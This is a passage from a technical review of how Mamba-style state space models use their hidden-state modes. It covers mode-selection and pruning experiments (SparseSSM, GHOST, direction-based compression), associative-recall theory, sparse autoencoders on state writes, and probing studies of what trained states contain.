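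Slow modes enter and leave the chosen set most often. Bhattacharya scores this instability as 4p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of windows in which a mode is among the top eight. The score is 0 if a mode is always in or always out of the set, and 1 if it is in the set half the time. It averaged 0.78 for the slowest tenth of modes and about 0.3 for fast ones. A mode scores 0.78 if it is in the set for either 73 or 27 percent of windows.

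The slow modes also have the most energy, typically more than ten times as much as the fast ones. They accumulate writes over many tokens, so their content depends on a longer stretch of the text. A mode with a long time constant can therefore matter for a long time, but it is harder to predict whether it will matter in a particular text.

### The write map causes most of the change

Bhattacharya tested whether the write map B_t, the read map C_t or the step size Δ_t changes which modes are important by replacing each in turn with its average over many texts and recalculating the contributions. The table gives the error of the same-window set divided by that of the fixed set. A value of 1 means that choosing modes for each window does not reduce the error.

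| What is held constant | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write map B_t | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read map C_t | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size Δ_t | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The figures are medians, taken over the affected layers for Mamba-1 and over all layers for Mamba-2. Holding the write map constant removed nearly all of the advantage, but holding the step size constant hardly changed it. Restoring the total output energy to its original level made no difference, so the result is not a side effect of weaker outputs.

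Bhattacharya's further description of the write map as largely sufficient to produce the effect seems too strong. With only B_t free to vary, the ratio in Mamba-1 was 0.87, meaning that the same-window set reduced the error by 13 percent, compared with 30 percent in the real layer. The write map appears to be necessary, but much of the effect depends on how it combines with the read map.

The result for the step size fits the equations, since all modes in a Mamba-1 channel, and all coordinates of a Mamba-2 head, share Δ_t. The step size still matters, as the recall test by Huang and colleagues showed. It controls when a channel stores and forgets information, while the write map controls where in the channel that information goes.

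This is a problem for pruning methods that treat the step size as a measure of activity. *PerfMamba* (Asif, Kashaniyan and colleagues, 2025) ranks state coordinates by their average Δ and removes the lowest. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, removing up to 30 percent lowered accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks by an average of 0.7 percent. But accuracy on some of these tasks depends little on the state. With 90 percent removed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell only from 65 to 60 percent. On OpenBookQA, accuracy stayed between 20 and 22 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

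Perplexity is a more demanding measure. When Bhattacharya kept half the modes of the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, choosing them by step size gave a perplexity of 52.5, compared with 14.16 when choosing them by energy. Menezes and Kyrillidis add that in Mamba-2, methods that rank by step size can rank only whole heads, because the coordinates within a head share one step size.

### Choosing modes with hindsight

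Bhattacharya then measured how well whole models predict text with half of their modes removed:

| Model | Half, same-window set | All modes | Half, fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 11.84 | 12.38 | 14.16 |
| Mamba-1, 790M | 7.75 | 8.05 | 8.78 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 6.66 | 6.82 | 7.43 |
| Falcon-Mamba, 7B | 4.44 | 4.48 | 4.82 |
| Mamba-2, 130M | 11.00 | 12.30 | 13.58 |
| Mamba-2, 780M | 7.33 | 8.07 | 8.53 |

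Every model has a lower perplexity with the same-window set than with all its modes. The program chooses this set after reading the whole window, including the tokens the model then has to predict. The choice can therefore carry information about those tokens, so the lower perplexity does not show that the other half of the modes were harmful. In the smallest Mamba-1, selecting 8 of 16 modes in each of about 37,000 channels can encode about 500,000 bits, while the model needs fewer than 4,000 bits to specify the 1,024 tokens of a window.

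The same-window perplexity is therefore an upper bound on what this way of choosing modes could achieve in practice, where the coming tokens are unknown. A fairer test chooses the modes on the first half of each window and measures perplexity on the second half:

| Model | All modes | Fixed set | Chosen on first half | Chosen on whole window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 10.37 | 12.19 | 11.69 | 10.14 |
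| Mamba-1, 790M | 6.78 | 7.49 | 7.33 | 6.60 |

Choosing modes on the first half of a text recovers 25 percent of the possible gain in the smaller model and 18 percent in the larger one, and the pruned models no longer beat the full ones. Choosing them from 256 earlier tokens recovers only 2 to 6 percent, or 5 to 9 percent with a learned correction. So some of the change in mode use persists from one part of a text to the next, but most of the gain requires choosing modes from the same tokens they are used on.

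The choice of modes matters more when a task depends on distant context. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and that word is hard to guess from the final sentence alone. Keeping only a fixed half of the modes lowered the 790-million-parameter model's accuracy from 63 to 41 percent. A set chosen on each passage, again with hindsight, recovered 86 percent of that drop.

### Pruning Mamba with a fixed set

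To make a model smaller, engineers usually have to choose one set of modes for all texts. *SparseSSM* (Tuo and Wang, 2025) does this for Mamba-1 in two ways that test different things.

Tuo and Wang's main method sets half of the entries in the matrix A_log to zero. Mamba stores each continuous-time rate as a logarithm and recovers it as −e^(A_log), so zeroing an entry keeps the mode but replaces its learned rate with −1. In the 370-million-parameter model, this raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.32 to 19.27. Average accuracy on five reasoning tasks fell only from 47.49 to 47.47 percent, which Tuo and Wang report as no loss of accuracy. The rise in perplexity shows, though, that the individual decay rates matter for predicting text.

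The second method deletes whole coordinates, each from every channel at once. Removing half of the coordinates, and so half of the modes, gave a perplexity of 18.13 and an average accuracy of 46.31 percent. This raised perplexity slightly less than keeping all the modes and resetting half of the rates.

Tuo and Wang also noticed that the entries their main method chooses cluster in particular coordinates across channels. These coordinates might be redundant throughout a layer, which is plausible because all channels share each coordinate's write weight. However, their score multiplies a mode's energy by the square of its A_log entry, so any mode whose rate is close to −1 gets a low score. Mamba starts the same coordinate at −1 in every channel, so some of the clustering may come from initialization.

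The results of two ways of combining scores over time are further evidence that mode use varies. Adding up each entry's scores across all positions in a text and then choosing the lowest totals gave a perplexity of 81.2. Choosing the lowest scores at each position and then counting how often each entry was chosen gave a perplexity of 19.3. A few unrepresentative positions with very large values may dominate the sum.

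GHOST, a method by Menezes and Kyrillidis, removes coordinates from Mamba-2's state. It scores each coordinate by the energy of its contribution before the gate, which is its squared content times its squared read weight, averaged over sample texts. It prunes one layer at a time so that the scores for later layers reflect earlier deletions. Removing half the state of a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way raised perplexity from 13.17 to 14.23, while removing random coordinates raised it to 17.77.

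Ranking coordinates by the size of their weights gave 29.34, which is worse than random. Across the model's 6,144 coordinates, Menezes and Kyrillidis found no positive correlation between weight size and activity. An arbitrary choice of scale cannot explain this, because their measure of weight size multiplies write and read weights. They call coordinates with small weights but high activity "phantom" states, and those with large weights but little activity "corporeal" states. A coordinate's weights show how strongly it could respond, but its activity also depends on whether texts contain the inputs it responds to.

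Menezes and Kyrillidis suggest that GHOST finds coordinates that are important for the model in general, not only for English prose. After they chose coordinates on Wikipedia text, the pruned model solved 5.49 percent of a set of programming problems, compared with 6.71 percent for the full model. These scores are too low to be strong evidence. On LAMBADA, accuracy fell from 65.6 to 51.8 percent, so a considerable loss of memory can raise perplexity by only one point.

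Bhattacharya ran GHOST on two Mamba-2 models and got perplexities of 13.98 and 8.77, slightly higher than the 13.58 and 8.53 of the fixed sets in the table above. Giving GHOST the same sample texts hardly changed this. The two fixed-set methods differ much less from each other than from the same-window choice.

### Directions and coordinates in Mamba-2

For Mamba-2, part of the loss from keeping a fixed set comes from choosing among coordinates rather than among all directions of the state. Because all coordinates of a head share one decay, a program can rotate the state before removing part of it. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, estimate from sample texts how strongly the model writes to and reads from each direction, then keep the directions that are strong in both. Nazari and Rusch had trouble building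 a rotation into a model's weights. Shang and colleagues instead rotate B_t and C_t after the convolution and SiLU, which adds less than 1 percent to prompt-processing time.

They compared several methods on five models. The table shows the average rise in perplexity:

| What remains | Half of the state | Quarter of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates chosen by GHOST | 1.6 | 111 |
| Coordinates, simpler energy ranking | 1.5 | 19.2 |
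| Directions, same number in every layer | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Directions, more in layers that need them | 0.3 | 1.3 |

One model where GHOST failed badly accounts for most of the 111. Even so, switching from coordinates to directions halves the performance lost when half the state is removed. The best 64 coordinates capture only about 70 percent of the 64-dimensional subspace that the direction-based method keeps. They would capture 55 percent of a randomly oriented subspace and all of one aligned with the axes. So Mamba-2's coordinates align only slightly better than random axes with the directions the layer uses.

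If a Mamba-2 layer writes in different directions within one fixed subspace, the contributions of single coordinates will vary from text to text. Some of the change in mode use that Bhattacharya found in Mamba-2 may therefore result from the choice of axes. This explanation does not work for Mamba-1, where the decay rates fix the axes.

The rotated directions are not natural units either. When Shang and colleagues used different sample texts, the subspace stayed similar, but individual directions within it turned by up to 90 degrees. Many of these directions are almost equally important, so small differences in the data change which ones the method selects.

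The experiments also show that perplexity is a poor measure of some kinds of memory. The models had to recall a five-digit number from earlier in a 512-token text. With a quarter of the state, they kept 5 percent of their original recall when every layer had the same number of directions, and 77 percent when the layers that needed more directions had more. In the smallest model, two ways of dividing the same total number of directions among layers differed by only 2 percent in perplexity but sixfold in recall.

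### How constant a mode's role is

Because the transition matrix is diagonal, the layer's output splits exactly into contributions from each mode. Researchers can therefore test claims about a mode by calculating what it added to the output on a given text. The split does not by itself show that modes are meaningful units, since it would work just as well in an untrained Mamba.

The modes that matter most are largely the same from one input to another. In the smallest Mamba-1, keeping eight random modes per channel gives a perplexity of 127, compared with 14.16 for the fixed set and 12.38 for the full model, so a mode's average importance is a useful guide to its importance in a new text. The sets chosen for different windows also overlap heavily. The distances that Bhattacharya reports imply that windows from different domains typically share about 6.6 of their 8 modes and two halves of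 the same window about 7, compared with 4 for two random sets.

Changing one or two of the modes chosen for deletion can still double a layer's error, because the error consists only of what the deleted modes would have contributed. Deleting a slow mode with a large contribution makes the error large even when the other choices are right.

Which modes matter depends only slightly on subject matter. A simple classifier can tell prose, code and technical text apart with 99.7 percent accuracy from the energies of a layer's modes. But choosing a fixed set of modes for each type of text recovers only 2 to 6 percent of the gain from choosing modes for each window. The important modes also change within a single text, over a few hundred tokens, so labels such as "code mode" would miss most of the variation.

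## What trained hidden states contain

Researchers can calculate a mode's contribution to the output exactly, but they can't tell from this what the mode has stored. If state coordinates are natural units of memory, they should be able to find recognizable content, such as a name, in one or a few of them. Most relevant experiments have been on something larger, such as a whole state, a channel or a layer's output.

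### Recall as a hash table

In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues examined whole states. They trained small models on associative recall, in which a model reads pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7 and must answer 3 when B appears again. To find the mechanism, they reduced Mamba to one layer with a short convolution and a linear recurrence, without gates, nonlinear functions or decay.

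The convolution gives each position access to the previous token as well as the current one, so when the layer reaches the 3, it can write the value 3 under the key B. If every word had its own coordinate, the state would be a table with a 1 for each stored pair and 0 everywhere else. For a vocabulary of 1,024 words, that table would have about a million entries.

The trained models give each word a code, a list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary, and the codes of different words are nearly perpendicular. Koren and colleagues compare this to hashing, a standard way for programs to store items under short codes. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that suitable codes exist and that their length need only grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

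Suppose the keys A and B have the codes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, −0.28), and the layer stores the number 5 under A and 2 under B. The state is then

5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.96, −0.28) = (4.92, 3.44)

Neither coordinate holds a 5 or a 2. Taking the state's inner product with A's code gives 5.7 instead of 5, and with B's code gives 3.8 instead of 2. These errors are large because the two codes overlap, with an inner product of 0.35. The typical overlap between random codes with N coordinates is 1/√N, so it falls from 0.25 for 16 coordinates to 0.09 for 128.

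Values have codes too, with D numbers each. When the model looks up a key, every other stored pair adds an error of about 1/√(ND) to the score of each word. The errors from F pairs partly cancel, so together they come to about √(F/(ND)). The correct word scores about 1 and has to beat the largest of V noisy scores, where V is the vocabulary size. Including the error from the correct pair's own value code, the probability of correct recall for a single query is about

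Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs, 1,024 words and 16 state coordinates, the formula gives 95 percent for value codes of 58 numbers. About 930 numbers then do the work of the million-entry table.

Koren and colleagues found that trained linear models follow this curve closely. Full Mamba layers follow it after one constant is adjusted to fit. As the theory predicts, a model with four layers of 3 state coordinates each recalls about as well as a model with one layer of 12.

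The raw states of the trained models show no clear pattern. The researchers multiplied the state on one side by the weights that produce the output and on the other by the weights that compute queries. The stored pairs stand out in the resulting table, which is indexed by words.

Any linear layer that recalls accurately must produce a readable projected table, because the table lists the scores that the layer would give for every possible query. The weights are better evidence for the proposed mechanism. When combined in ways that don't depend on how the coordinates are rotated, they match the query against the token before each stored value and then output that value.

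The algebra also predicts the unreadable coordinates, because a recurrence without decay has no preferred axes. The experiment shows that a state can hold perfectly readable content even when its coordinates look random. It leaves open whether this also happens in an ordinary Mamba-1, whose decay rates fix the axes.

### A dictionary of writes

Researchers can learn the readable directions from a model's activity instead of deriving them from its weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs a model's internal activity from a long list of learned units, using only a few at a time. Researchers usually train one on the residual stream, where each unit is a vector.

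Young trained such networks on the states of single heads. In Gated DeltaNet, each token writes a rank-one table, whose rows are all multiples of the same list of numbers. WriteSAE's units have this shape too, so a unit can replace a write. The main dictionary comes from a layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with Gated DeltaNet layers. Only 316 of the dictionary's 2,048 units were active on held-out text. One unit responds to separators next to list numbers, and another to pieces of names that the text has just introduced.

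To test the units, Young replaced a write with the most active learned unit, let the model continue, and measured how much its predictions changed. At 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions, this substitution changed the predictions less than deleting the write did. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, the same was true at 88.1 percent of 2,500 positions.

Deletion is a weak baseline, however. The median disturbance from a learned unit was 37 percent of that from deletion in the middle of three Gated DeltaNet layers, 73 and 71 percent in the other two, and 60 percent in Mamba-2. Random units caused more disturbance than deletion in every case, so the learned directions do matter.

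It is less clear that the special shape of the units matters. In Gated DeltaNet, units from an ordinary autoencoder worked equally well after Young reduced each to its best rank-one approximation. In Mamba-2, only the decay is diagonal. Each write multiplies the channels' inputs by the write map, so it also has rank one. WriteSAE nevertheless uses units of another shape for Mamba-2, on the grounds that the model's update is diagonal.

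The method also failed on a head of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where replacing writes with learned units worked better than deleting them at only 48 percent of positions. The dictionary for this head reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's dictionary did, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the learned units can replace writes.

When Young retrained the dictionary on the same language model from different random starting points, under 1 percent of individual units recurred. The number of units that closely resemble actual writes was much more stable, varying by 4 to 12 percent. A single unit therefore belongs to one of many possible ways to divide up the state, whereas the modes of a trained Mamba-1 are the same however anyone analyses it.

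A learned dictionary shows that useful directions need not be coordinate axes, because each unit can combine many coordinates. However, its success is compatible with any choice of axes, so it cannot show that the axes are meaningless. Rotating the state's coordinates keeps rank-one tables rank-one and preserves distances, so a rotated copy of the dictionary works exactly as well. Evidence about the axes would have to come from the units themselves, for example from finding that most of them involve only one or two state coordinates. Comparing learned units with deletion and with random units does not test this. Gated DeltaNet also has no modal basis to compare the learned units with, because its transitions do not commute.

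### Studies of layer outputs

Several studies of Mamba's internal representations examine layer outputs. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of Mamba-130M and matched its 12,288 units with those of a small transformer. They class 99.98 percent of the units as aligned, but they set the threshold after looking at the scores. Even in the best pair, both units were active on only 41 percent of the tokens where either was active. At any threshold, the comparison concerns layer outputs, and a hidden state in any coordinates could produce the same outputs.

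Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, changed a layer's activity instead of describing it. They recorded activations from the SSM block of one layer, divided them into 768 "subspaces", and kept those that varied strongly and whose removal hurt predictions. Multiplying these by 5 or by 2 raised performance on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27 percent across seven models. (The conference abstract of *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* gives the same average for five models.)

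In Mamba-130M, the selection kept 668 of the 768 subspaces, so the intervention amplifies most of the block's output. The gain suggests that the layer's output was too weak relative to the rest of the network. It provides little evidence about which directions carry which information, and none about the layer's 24,576 individual modes.

### Why probes of the raw state disagree

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) tested whether Mamba-130M's final state could serve as a summary of a sentence. They trained small classifiers on the state without changing the model. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, the classifier gave the same answer for all 1,043 sentences and scored 0, the same as guessing. Classifiers that used the layer's outputs scored about 0.25. The states of unrelated sentences also pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine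 similarity of 0.9999.

Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 modes in each channel before classification, so the classifier never received the state's coordinates. Averaging removes every difference between the modes, and the result depends on their arbitrary scale.

States with a high cosine similarity can still contain information that distinguishes them. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but their second coordinates differ in sign. On film reviews, the same averaged state varied enough between sentences for a classifier to distinguish positive from negative opinions with 79.0 percent accuracy, compared with 84.4 percent for averaged layer outputs.

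Probes that receive every coordinate can recover information from a trained hidden state. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave a person's name, followed by a long list of people, to two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the probing experiment, each entry paired a person with one of 20 professions. After the model had read past the named person's entry, linear probes on a layer's full state could identify that person's profession. The probes did this better, and in earlier layers, when a marker word preceded the entry.

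This is direct evidence that raw states contain specific facts in an accessible form, at least in these larger models. It does not show that the facts are in particular coordinates, because a linear probe can weight the coordinates in any way. If the state were multiplied by any invertible matrix, another linear probe would make the same predictions.

Yarden and colleagues also intervened on the step sizes, using phone numbers instead of professions. When they copied the step sizes of the ten digits from a run with the marker into a run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level it had with the marker. Multiplying these step sizes by a constant could make recall almost perfect or almost always wrong. All the coordinates of a Mamba-2 head share a step size, so these experiments control whether a head keeps an item, not which coordinates hold it.

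### Channels with long and short memories

The best evidence that decay rates correspond to different functions comes from whole channels. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked whom one of the people likes. The model recalled the first and last statements better than those in the middle, as people often do with lists.

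To explain why the first statement in a list has an advantage in recall, one study looked for channels in which more than 70 percent of the modes keep at least 70 percent of their content from the start of the list to the question. It then erased the memory of these channels at the first statement, in the three layers with the most such channels. Recall of that statement fell sharply, while erasing the same number of random channels had little effect. Results were similar in a smaller Mamba, though the effect was weaker on longer lists.

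The criterion selects channels whose modes hardly differ. With Mamba's default rates, at least 12 of the 16 modes must keep 70 percent, so the slowest mode keeps at least 97 percent and the fastest at least 62 percent. These channels retain the first statement mainly because their step sizes stay tiny throughout the list, not because of any one mode's rate.

*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) divides channels into local ones, which respond only to recent tokens, and global ones, which can reach back across a whole training text. It classifies each channel by the average fraction of content that its modes keep over the length of a training text. That average can hide large differences between modes. With the default rates, if the slowest mode keeps 50 percent, the next keeps 25 percent and the average over all 16 is only 6 percent.

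Mamba-130M was trained on texts of 2,000 tokens, and its global channels did not retain information from much further back when the text had 16,000. Ye and colleagues therefore made the global channels skip tokens whose step sizes were small, so that the state neither decayed nor took in new information at those tokens. This kept the total decay close to what it had been in training. On one benchmark of long texts, it raised accuracy to as much as 4.8 times that of the unmodified model. Ye and colleagues left the local channels unchanged, so the improvement must come from the longer memory of the global ones.

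Decay rates alone can also predict what a channel does. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) ranked the channels of Mamba models by their trained decay rates, ignoring step sizes. For 672 facts, such as who owns Beats Music, they blocked information flow from the subject's name to the last token in nine consecutive layers. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of the channels had about the same effect as blocking them all, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had almost no effect.

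Part of this result follows from the definition of decay, since a channel whose state decays within a token or two cannot retain a name across a sentence. But the models could have stored the name in both slow and moderately fast channels, and the experiment suggests that they rely on the slow ones.

### Timescales and content

The studies differ in what they examined, and also in whether the model's decay rates could fix the state coordinates at all:

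| Study | Object examined | Do coordinates within a channel or head have different decay rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues | Whole state | No, there is no decay |
| Young | Writes to one head | No |
| Yarden and colleagues | Whole state of a layer | No |
| Wagh and Singh | State averaged over modes | Yes |
| Airlangga and colleagues | Channels | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues | Channels | Yes |
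| Endy and colleagues | Channels | In Mamba-1 only |
| Sunku Mohan and colleagues | Activations of an SSM block | Yes in Mamba-130M, but not examined |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Residual stream | Yes, but not examined |

The evidence that content lies in mixtures of coordinates comes from models whose recurrence would allow such mixtures anyway. Most of the evidence for functional timescales comes from models with distinct decay rates, but those studies treat all the modes of a channel as one unit. Neither group of studies tests whether a single mode of Mamba-1 holds recognizable content.

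In Mamba-1, a single mode is unlikely to store anything as specific as a name. Each channel receives one number per token, and each of its modes stores a weighted sum of those numbers. If the layer represents a name as a pattern across hundreds of channels, the name also enters the state as a pattern across hundreds of modes. A single mode could store a simpler feature, such as whether a quotation is open, but only if a single channel carries that feature.

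Modes can therefore have characteristic timescales even when content is distributed across many of them. For example, a group of slow modes in different channels can preserve a name together. The pattern across the group identifies the name, and the shared slow decay determines how long it lasts. Present evidence suggests that decay rates are useful labels for such groups, but there is little evidence for labelling individual modes by their content.

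### The missing control

A direct test would look for the same content in the modal basis and in randomly mixed coordinates. De Varda and colleagues made this comparison for residual streams, and Shang and colleagues made a related comparison for Mamba-2, measuring how strongly the model uses each direction. The test still needs to be run on the states of a model such as Mamba-1, whose modes have different decay rates.

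Researchers would first rescale every mode to the same variance on sample texts, since otherwise a few large, slow modes would dominate every mixture. They would then apply one random rotation to the 16 coordinates of each channel and measure how well single coordinates predict a property of the text before and after rotation. The test must use single coordinates, or very few, because a linear probe on the full state would do equally well before and after rotation. Choosing the best coordinates on one set of texts and scoring them on another would avoid counting chance matches, and repeating the test with many random rotations would show how much the scores vary by chance.

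The same comparison works for interventions. To delete a direction q of length 1 from the state x at some token, the program replaces x with

x − (q · x) q

and then continues as usual. If q lies along an axis, this deletes one mode, and otherwise it deletes a mixture. If modes are natural units, deleting one should affect a narrower range of predictions than deleting a mixture that changes the output by the same total amount.

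Mixing modes within channels may be too weak a test. Modes with similar rates hold nearly the same content when they receive the same input, so a mixture of them can resemble any one of them. A stronger test would also mix modes from different channels, once among modes with similar half-lives on the text and once among modes with very different ones. If content becomes harder to find only when modes with very different half-lives are mixed, timescales matter but individual modes do not. If mixing modes with similar half-lives also makes content harder to find, single modes carry content of their own.

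An untrained network should go through the same tests. Its modes already decay at different rates, so single modes may predict how long ago something happened better than mixtures do, even though the network has learned nothing about language.
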